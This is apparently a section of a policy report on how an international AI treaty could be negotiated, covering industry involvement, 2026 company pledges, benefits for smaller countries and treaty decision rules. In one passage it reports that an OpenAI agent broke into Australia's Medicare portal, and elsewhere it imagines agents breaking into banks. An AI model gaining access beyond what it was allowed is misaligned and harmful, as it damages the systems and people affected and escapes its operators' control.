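The American drug industry took the opposite position on biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspections, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add some. The drug companies' association, PhRMA, could accept investigations of suspected violations but resisted routine visits, because an inspector might learn a valuable process or take a strain of microbe. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not catch cheats, and the talks collapsed. The industry's objections gave the Bush administration a respectable reason to refuse, but it is hard to say how much they influenced the decision, since the administration also wanted to keep inspectors out of its biodefence laboratories and disliked several other treaties.

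Governments treated tobacco companies as opponents because of the companies' past conduct. In 2000 a World Health Organization (WHO) inquiry found, from the companies' own documents, that they had worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programme. The next year, during the treaty talks, three of the largest companies announced their own marketing standards. Article 5.3 of the WHO's 2003 tobacco convention obliges members to protect health policy from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships with them. More than 180 parties have joined the convention, though the United States has not ratified it.

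| | Chemicals | Drugs | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies stood to lose | Almost no sales, some secrecy | Secrets worth billions | Much of their business |
| Could inspectors catch a cheat? | Often, by checking quantities | Doubtful, since a few microbes can multiply | Hardly needed, since most duties are public laws |
| What companies faced without a treaty | Export controls and a bad name | Business as usual | National health laws |
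| What negotiators needed from them | Knowledge of how plants work | Knowledge of how plants work | Very little |

The main difference is what the treaty threatened. Nerve gas was not part of a normal chemical company's business, and after Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s the industry was glad to distance itself from such weapons. Drug companies did not want to make weapons either, but inspections endangered what they valued most, and they lost nothing if the treaty failed.

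AI could resemble any of these cases, depending on how strict the treaty is. If it required only testing and incident reports, developers could go on selling their models, much as chemical firms went on selling solvents. Intrusive inspections would put developers in a position more like that of the drug companies, because an inspector could remember a training method and repeat it to a competitor. A ban on superintelligence would threaten the product that investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are funding, and negotiators should expect resistance like the tobacco industry's. But they could not exclude the companies, which hold most of the evidence.

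It would make sense for companies to help design and rehearse inspections, while governments alone decide the limits. Rehearsals could start before there is a treaty, and Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company. But the chemical firms helped partly because they expected something worse without a treaty, as DuPont did when it came to support limits on CFCs. American AI developers have little to fear at home so far. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement".

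### What negotiators could offer

The smallest concession would be to limit only the most dangerous work. Amodei suggests that for 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much stronger model, it should not use that model to develop the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, according to InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026). Suppose that each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model would do work that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by 15 days. If the new model doubled the pace, the delay would be 45 days. A 14-day wait would delay them by a little over two days in the first case and a week in the second. Either wait therefore slows research only a little now, but would slow it more as AI takes over more of the work. Governments would have to leave misuse by customers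 to other rules, and they would still need a workable definition of capabilities research.

A safe harbour goes further and lists work that needs no permission. The chemical convention lets a laboratory make up to 100 grams a year of even the most restricted chemicals for research or medicine without declaring them. An AI treaty could do the same for small training runs, safety research and medical uses of existing models, which would suit start-ups and universities. But somebody doing exempt work could discover a far cheaper way to train a dangerous system, and small size is a much less reliable sign of safety in AI than in chemistry.

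Companies of every size would benefit from having one set of rules instead of many. The White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. A treaty could extend this idea across borders by exempting a model tested in one member country from further tests in the others. Small firms would save the most relative to their size, which partly answers Sacks's objection. But countries that wanted stricter tests would have to give them up, and the EU would probably object. If members could still add their own tests, the exemption would lose most of its appeal.

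Chemical companies obtained strong protection for their secrets, and AI developers will want at least as much, even though secrecy makes inspectors' findings less convincing to a rival. One compromise is to let a company mark information as confidential but let the inspectors decide what information they need to support their conclusions.

Governments could also answer the argument about lost benefits by paying for what people most want from AI. They might buy computing time on existing models for medical research, or give faster planning approval to data centres that accept inspection. Investors would then have some income to offset slower growth. This would cost public money, and it would give companies more chips that they might one day use to break the limits.

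An expiry date reassures those who think the danger is exaggerated, because they can expect the limits to lapse if they are right. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, first ran for 25 years because countries such as Italy and West Germany would not accept a permanent one. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But a treaty can also expire with nothing to replace it, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, did in February 2026. As an AI limit neared its end, companies might stockpile chips and prepare a huge training run for the day after it expired.

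Officials who worry about rivals would want a different provision, such as a release clause that let members resume training if an outsider crossed the threshold. The United States might never accept a limit without one, but a single violation or false alarm could then lead all members to resume training.

### What companies signed in 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They also agreed to appoint a team to stop their systems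 from breaking into other people's. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a breach. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" but did not name any. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

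The Paris Call of 9 November asked for somewhat more and attracted a different group. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands lists the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies it lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone from its list and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Bessent joined the discussion.

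CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth, and the text contains no shared limits on risk. Its firmest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds nothing where an authority has done neither. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help, but they did not commit to building one.

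Of the companies on these lists, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the one that left the checking to their own boards. A company may have many reasons for not signing a declaration, and Hassabis's support for a global pact suggests that Google is not opposed in principle. Still, these four companies' choices give negotiators little reason to expect them to volunteer for outside supervision.

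### Guarding against capture

The companies' proposals have critics on both sides. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that start-ups cannot afford. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei asked to slow it.

One way to judge the charge is to ask whether a proposal burdens its sponsor more than it burdens others. Amodei's waiting period does, since it would bind whoever had just trained the strongest model, often Anthropic, and would not affect start-ups. His audits fit Sacks's description better. OpenAI's principles are too vague to judge this way. The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on the essay in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called them a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit without a number is also the easiest kind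 for companies to capture, because someone has to set the number later and the companies know the most.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Görgen. It would decide how companies should report incidents. OpenAI's own record shows why governments should not leave that decision to the authority. The company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A private body could still write useful technical standards for governments to adopt or change, but it would be dangerous for a treaty to accept them automatically.

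Amodei's main safeguard is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. That access is not enough if the company chooses and pays the evaluators, as it would choose its auditor under the White House commitment. A treaty body could assign them instead and charge developers by how much computing power they use, so that large firms paid more than small ones. The evaluators would report to the government and the company at the same time. Governments could follow the tobacco guidelines by publishing a record of every meeting with developers, and could let companies comment on proposed limits without voting on them.

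Employees can also act as a check on AI companies. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for such people. A treaty could go further and let staff report directly to the treaty body, in case their government was reluctant to hear that its leading company had a problem.

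Keeping companies out of the final decisions also risks losing their support for ratification. In 1997 the powerful chemical industry lobbied the US Senate in favour of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty that the leading developers opposed would need 67 Senate votes without that kind of help.

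## What would countries without frontier AI want in return for joining?

Most countries train no frontier models, so they would give up little at first by signing a treaty. Their governments still want computing power and money, protection when a foreign model causes damage in their country, and a part in writing the rules. Two earlier treaties promised poorer countries technology in return for their cooperation, and neither has delivered everything those countries expected.

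### Why a treaty needs them

Countries without frontier AI have bargaining power partly because of their votes. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, has 134 members, more than two thirds of the UN. If they voted together at a conference with a two-thirds rule, they could adopt or block a text, but they could not make the United States or China ratify it.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the main reason to include these countries is legitimacy. They expect rules written only by AI powers to reflect those powers' interests, and note that existing international initiatives on AI leave out 118 countries. Legitimacy alone will not stop a training run, but it would help with enforcement. A treaty would rely on customs officers to report smuggled chips and on regulators to take illegal models off the market, and governments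 that had no say in the rules have less reason to order that work.

Developers could also use these countries to escape the treaty. If members limited training at home, a developer might move its training to a non-member with cheap electricity. As better training methods reduce the number of chips a run needs, more countries could host one or train a model themselves, so negotiators will be able to safely ignore fewer of them.

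Minerals give a few countries some leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of the world's tantalum, which is used in electronic components, and Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper. But withholding these minerals would probably hurt the miners well before the chip-makers. Access to customers may give countries more leverage. President Macron suggested at a UN summit in Barbados in November that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados could not enforce such a rule alone, but fifty countries together might be able to.

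### The fear of a permanent disadvantage

Many of these governments worry that a treaty would legally entrench their position far behind the leading AI countries. Camelli and de Mooij cite UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, while American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

Whether the fear is justified depends on the kind of limit. A single ceiling on training would stop the leaders first. Others could keep growing until they reached it, which would narrow the gap, although the leaders would keep the models and chips they already had. A rule that reserved frontier work for a few existing laboratories would be much harder to accept, because a country without one when the treaty began might never get one. It would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five countries as nuclear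 powers because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

### What Article IV delivered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to renounce them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

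A good deal of help followed. The IAEA supports projects in about 150 countries, mostly in health, farming and nuclear safety. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a cattle disease, by releasing males sterilised with radiation. Nuclear power spread much less widely, and South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station.

Resentment remains, partly because the duties are funded more reliably than the benefits. Members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, whereas most technical help depends on voluntary contributions. Article IV also doesn't set how much help rich countries must give, so nobody can say exactly when one has failed to do its share.

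Export controls caused a more serious dispute. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and held back technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, even from countries that had joined the treaty. Many developing countries considered this a breach of Article IV. In 2008 the group made an exception that let its members sell reactors and fuel to India, which had never joined the treaty. This gave countries that had renounced nuclear weapons reason to doubt that they had gained much by doing so.

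The suppliers were responding to a real danger, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But governments had promised the fullest exchange before they set limits on it. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to list at the start what they intend to withhold. They could also set an amount for the benefits, fund them from compulsory dues and reserve them for members.

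### Pathogens in return for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, links the two sides of the exchange more closely. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Developing countries insisted on the link because rich countries had bought up the first COVID-19 vaccines. Indonesia had shown in 2007 that samples gave countries leverage. It withheld bird flu viruses from the WHO because it might not be able to afford the vaccines that companies made from them.

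In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production as they made it, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices, The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported. Companies made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part in such a scheme, the WHO would have had about 2.2 billion doses to distribute, at least 1.1 billion of them free.

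Developing countries gained less on technology, which was the last point in dispute after a final session of more than 24 hours (*Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, 2025). In the adopted text, governments agree to promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), so a company that owns a patent can still refuse.

Negotiators left the details of the exchange to a still unfinished annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until WHO members adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Members missed their first deadline, in May 2026. By mid-November they had held nine rounds of talks without agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported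 considerable progress in the ninth round. Three more rounds are due between January and March, and the new deadline is May 2027.

The main dispute is over how binding the obligations on each side of the exchange should be. In May, Namibia warned against a text that used "shall" for obligations to share pathogens but "options" for obligations to share benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. African governments want binding contracts between the WHO and manufacturers. The EU replies that the terms must not discourage research or deter companies from joining. The EU has a point, because companies join by choice and those that stay out share nothing.

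Developing countries kept their leverage by tying the sharing of samples to the sharing of vaccines, but more than eighteen months after adoption, neither is being shared under the agreement. An AI treaty could stall in the same way if its limits on training had to wait for a deal on benefits. Most countries would also have less to bargain with. A country with an outbreak holds samples that vaccine makers need at once, but few countries have anything that frontier AI developers need as urgently. Any promise of benefits also depends on whoever produces them. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so American vaccine makers will take part only if they volunteer. American AI developers might have just as little obligation to share if the United States stayed out of a treaty.

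### What an AI treaty could offer

The offers on AI are still vague. The Barbados summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. Xinhua reported that participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. The UN had planned no negotiated outcome. Its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the risk framework under discussion was "not a treaty", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). So nobody is required to supply the processors or to accept limits in return for using them.

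A pool need not be very expensive. At about $30,000 each, a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $30 million, plus the building, servers and electricity. Using them may be harder. Camelli and de Mooij point out that countries also need broadband and skilled people. They suggest data sets in more languages, AI services that work by text message, and a voluntary trust fund. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could also pay for training. If contributions to these funds are voluntary, poorer countries will have the same complaint they have about nuclear aid.

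A share of developers' revenue would be steadier. Vaccine makers and other companies that use the WHO's influenza network already pay a combined $28 million a year towards pandemic preparation. If frontier developers together earned $200 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $2 billion, more than eight times the yearly budget of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund for 2027–29. Companies would resist the levy, and might prefer the arrangement in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020), under which they would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. That promise costs them almost nothing today, so it would do little for a government that needs teachers and power lines now.

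Countries can already get access to AI models without a treaty, so offering it gives them less reason to join. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download, and the United States promotes exports of American chips and software. A treaty that banned the release of powerful models would take away something that poorer countries already have, and they would want compensation.

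Protection may be a better offer, since those suppliers seldom include it. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thinks a developer should pay if its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She called this "a condition of the sale". A cut-off switch would not stop an attack by an agent running in another country, so Barbados would also need prompt warnings and help from outside experts. A treaty could provide both, along with tests in local languages, since the UN's scientific panel has found that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

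### Would sharing spread the danger?

The benefits offered for joining could add to the danger the treaty is meant to reduce. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Other scholars dispute how much the help caused this, and most recipients never tried to build a bomb, although India's 1974 test showed that the danger was real.

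Even a modest pool of 1,000 H100 GPUs could do about 1.3 × 10^25 useful operations in a year, which is over the compute threshold that Anthropic has proposed. To reduce this risk, the pool's operator could check who the users are, log their work and admit inspectors. It could also keep the chips in weakly connected groups of 128, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Each group could then do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations a year, about a sixth of the threshold, and the pool could still run finished models for hospitals and ministries. A single year of better training methods would close that gap, so the supervision would have to tighten over time.

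Another reply is to share the services of a model but not its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can't recall weights once it has handed them over, and the recipient can remove the safeguards. If the developer runs the model itself, it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who keep making them. Withholding the weights makes good sense for the most capable systems but matters less for older ones, especially if models of similar ability are already free to download.

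Recipients would dislike depending on a supplier that could cut them off during a trade dispute. A treaty body could partly address this by keeping enough computing power to run a capable model for countries that had lost access through no fault of their own. Someone would have to supply the model, and the treaty body would need to guard its weights closely. The IAEA does something similar for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails, and they can use it without giving up their right to enrich uranium.

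Governments that distrust supervised access to AI have asked for a very similar arrangement in the pandemic talks. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) explains the Africa Group's "federated model", in which samples and data stay with the country or region that has them and manufacturers must sign contracts to use them. An AI developer that kept its weights but offered access under contract would be following the same principle. African negotiators might accept this more readily if the contracts were as hard to escape as the ones they want vaccine makers to sign.

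### Getting a small country into the room

A government also needs people who can negotiate, and many have very few. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to Guterres. If treaty talks split into five simultaneous working groups, a delegation of two would miss at least three. All-night sessions like the one that ended the pandemic talks are also much easier for a delegation large enough to work in shifts.

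Money for travel is the simplest help. The UN's climate secretariat runs a fund that pays for delegates from poorer countries, but donations do not always cover the need. The UN gave the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it also depends on voluntary contributions. Camelli and de Mooij recommend online consultations, written submissions and regional workshops, which cost less than flights to Geneva. These methods work better for gathering views than for the last days of a negotiation, when delegates often settle disputes in corridors.

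Advisers can make up for some of the missing staff. Legal Response International, a charity in London, gives poorer countries free legal advice during climate talks. A similar service for AI talks would need engineers as well as lawyers, because a delegate who can't tell whether a compute threshold would cover a planned national data centre has to trust somebody else's answer. Small countries could also share specialists, as the small island states do on climate, though only on points where they have the same interests.

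AI might help with the paperwork. Climate negotiators can face more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of material. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI tool in Bonn that asked them questions, summarised their positions and looked for common ground. The World Economic Forum article *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that 91% of the participants found insights they would otherwise have missed and that coordination time fell by 60%. The founders of ComplexChaos, the start-up that makes the tool, wrote the article and took the figures from feedback after the sessions, so the figures are better evidence that the delegates liked the tool than that it improved their results.

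ComplexChaos uses OpenAI's models, so in talks on AI, a delegate who typed in the least their government would accept might be sending it to a company the treaty is meant to regulate. The treaty's secretariat could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers and letting each delegation keep its files separate.

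## Who should be in the room, and how should they decide?

Travel money and legal advice do little for a small country's delegates if they aren't invited, or if the rules let larger states ignore their objections. Governments have started treaty talks in different ways. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and asked everyone else to join. In 2017, states without nuclear weapons negotiated a ban on them while the nuclear powers stayed away. The UN has begun its work on AI with discussions open to every government.

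### Two powers write the draft

In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. An 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva took up the work, with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairs. In 1965 each proposed a draft, and they argued about West Germany for more than a year. The United States was considering a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to rule it out. The other members could do little until the two powers had settled this.

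On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted an identical draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Under this text, other states would give up nuclear weapons while the two powers promised little in return. The committee included eight countries that belonged to neither alliance, and they spent the next few months asking for more. Mexico wanted firmer promises of help with nuclear energy and a duty on the powers to negotiate disarmament. The powers included versions of both in their drafts of January 1968. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for signature on 1 July, ten months after the identical drafts.

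The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated quickly, and nearly every state has since joined. But countries that had no part in drafting it were slow to accept it. France had refused to take its seat on the drafting committee and China never had one, and neither joined until 1992. India had a seat but disliked the bargain and has never joined.

A similar approach would be harder for AI, because the two powers were mostly limiting other countries, while an AI treaty would have to limit its own drafters. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground is a closer precedent, because it restricted the countries that wrote it. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in Moscow in under two weeks, after years of failed talks, and more than 100 other states later joined. But the three countries accepted the ban only because they were willing to move their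 tests underground. The United States and China have so far agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, so a joint draft now would probably contain little more. If they did draft strict limits, they might be tempted to reserve frontier work for themselves, which other countries would resent as they do the privileges of the five nuclear powers.

### Willing states go ahead without the powers

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against the talks and to stay away if they began. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, at its parliament's request. On 7 July 2017, after four weeks of negotiation, 122 states voted for the treaty and the Netherlands cast the only vote against it.

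The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined it. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. Supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, even in countries that have them. There is little sign of this so far. China's arsenal nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and the other nuclear powers are modernising theirs.

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a more encouraging case. It grew out of frustration with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons. In 1996 the convention's members agreed only to limit the use of mines, because any one of them could block a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed it the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared.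 The ban has been less durable under threat. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from it since Russia invaded Ukraine.

Each country that gives up landmines spares some civilians, whatever other countries do, but countries that train no frontier models would protect nobody by promising not to train any. They would need leverage over the countries that do, and they would have more of it than the states that banned nuclear weapons, which supplied nothing the nuclear powers needed. A group that included the Netherlands and South Korea would have influence over the supply of chips, and one that included the EU could set conditions for selling AI services in a large market. But many of these countries are American allies, and the United States could press them to stay away, as it pressed allies in 2016 to stay out of the nuclear ban negotiations.

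### Every state talks from the start

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution as the UN's scientific panel. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both to a report by an advisory body that Guterres had set up. The Dialogue covers only civilian uses of AI. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet once a year to compare experience and discuss cooperation, and the chairs write a summary.

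Delegates would have had little time to negotiate a treaty at the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Five-minute speeches from each of the UN's 193 members would take 16 hours, or two full working days. The meeting mainly produced the panel's preliminary report and several initiatives that Guterres announced, including a pledge on child safety and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects, but none of these limits what a developer may train.

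Officials in Geneva that week openly said that agreement would be difficult, as Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, thought binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE thought it would be "difficult" to reach a treaty before the next Dialogue, due in 2027.

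The United States is the main obstacle. It had called the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. American companies have shown more interest than their government. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sit on a separate commission that the UN launched the same week to widen access to AI, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has a seat.

The Dialogue gives every country a hearing before anyone has written a draft, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations did not. It may also help governments without frontier AI find common positions. If the two leading powers later produced a text, a large group of countries that had already agreed on what they wanted would be better able to ask for changes, as Mexico did in 1967.

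### What a consensus rule does to a text

The outcome also depends on how many participants can block a decision. CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can stop a proposal. If each had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time.

The members agreed to take up autonomous weapons in November 2013, and an official group of experts has worked on them since 2017. By autumn 2026, most governments wanted to negotiate binding rules. In September, the Future of Life Institute counted more than 70 that said so. In November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation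 and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days a year and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The United States and Russia resisted. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Washington argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and preferred something closer to guidelines, a position India and Turkey shared. American diplomats formally asked at least six other governments to support their view of the draft the experts were discussing.

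*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes in the wording over the last days of the November conference. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but gives the successive texts in detail.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main phrases are in brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them |
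| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The members adopted the final version on 21 November. The group of experts has 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end. The rule allowed Russia to make the final objection, so the United States did not have to.

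The members had used the word "elaborate" before. In 2021 they told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022), and the mandate for the following year used almost the same phrase (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2023). The next mandate was for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the group's last session, in August 2026, its chair described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more", in a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The experts agreed on the elements on 4 September, as another United Nations transcript (2026) confirms. In five years, governments have moved from possible measures to the elements of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. This is real progress, but it is very slow, and any member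 can still stop it.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant step forward. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him as saying that the next stage should be to work out which weapons international law already forbids and which need regulation. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. Brazil had proposed such negotiations, and its ambassador told the Associated Press, "Diplomats are very slow" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

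A serious argument for consensus is that a government that can block a text has less reason to leave the talks. Rules on autonomous weapons would achieve little if the armed forces that build them stayed out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, was also negotiated by consensus. The rule did no great harm there because both superpowers had come to want the treaty. It does much more harm when a major power would rather have no agreement, since that government can prolong the talks indefinitely.

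Chairs can also interpret consensus less strictly. At the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final text. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that one country could not veto what all the others wanted and declared the text adopted. A chair could hardly treat the United States that way in talks on AI. The Law of the Sea conference had a more orderly solution, which let delegates vote only after they had exhausted their efforts at consensus. It adopted its convention by 130 votes to 4, over American opposition.

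### When every named state must ratify

Governments that lose a vote can still protect themselves through the rule on entry into force. The 1996 nuclear test ban cannot take effect until 44 listed states have all ratified it. These states took part in the final stage of the talks and had nuclear reactors, so the list covers every government that seemed able to build a bomb. Britain, Russia and China wanted to prevent any state from staying outside the treaty and continuing to test.

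Nine of the 44 are missing:

- **Never signed:** India, North Korea and Pakistan.
- **Signed but never ratified:** China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.
- **Ratified and then withdrew its ratification:** Russia, in 2023.

India had opposed the list from the start because it put pressure on India to join a treaty it had said it would not sign. India blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, where a majority vote was enough, and 158 states voted for it, with three against. The episode shows that governments can easily get around a veto on adoption, but that this helps little if the treaty contains another veto. Even if each of the 44 listed states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about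 one in ten.

The treaty has still had some effect. In its first 25 years, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests, and its monitoring network has operated despite the missing ratifications. But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

Drafters of an AI treaty would have good reason to require ratification by the United States and China before it takes effect, but each additional country they required would lower the odds of that happening. If the two powers each had a 60% chance of ratifying, the chance of getting both would be 36%. Adding four countries that matter for chips, each with a 90% chance, would lower it to 24%. The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America was to take effect only when all the countries in the region and the outside powers concerned had joined, but any state could waive that condition for itself.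 By 1969 eleven had done so and were bound by the treaty among themselves, and the last country in the region, Cuba, joined in 2002. A similar waiver in an AI treaty would let willing countries begin testing and reporting while they waited for the United States and China. It would be less suitable for a cap on training, which neither power would want to accept alone.

| Decision rule | Example | Who can stop it? | Result |
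|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Autonomous weapons talks | Any of 128 states | 13 years to reach a mandate |
| Vote by two thirds | Nuclear ban | More than a third of those voting | Finished in months, without the nuclear powers |
| Try for consensus, then vote | Law of the Sea | More than a third, after a delay | Adopted after nine years, without the United States |
| Every named state must ratify | Nuclear test ban | Any of 44 states | Not in force after 30 years |

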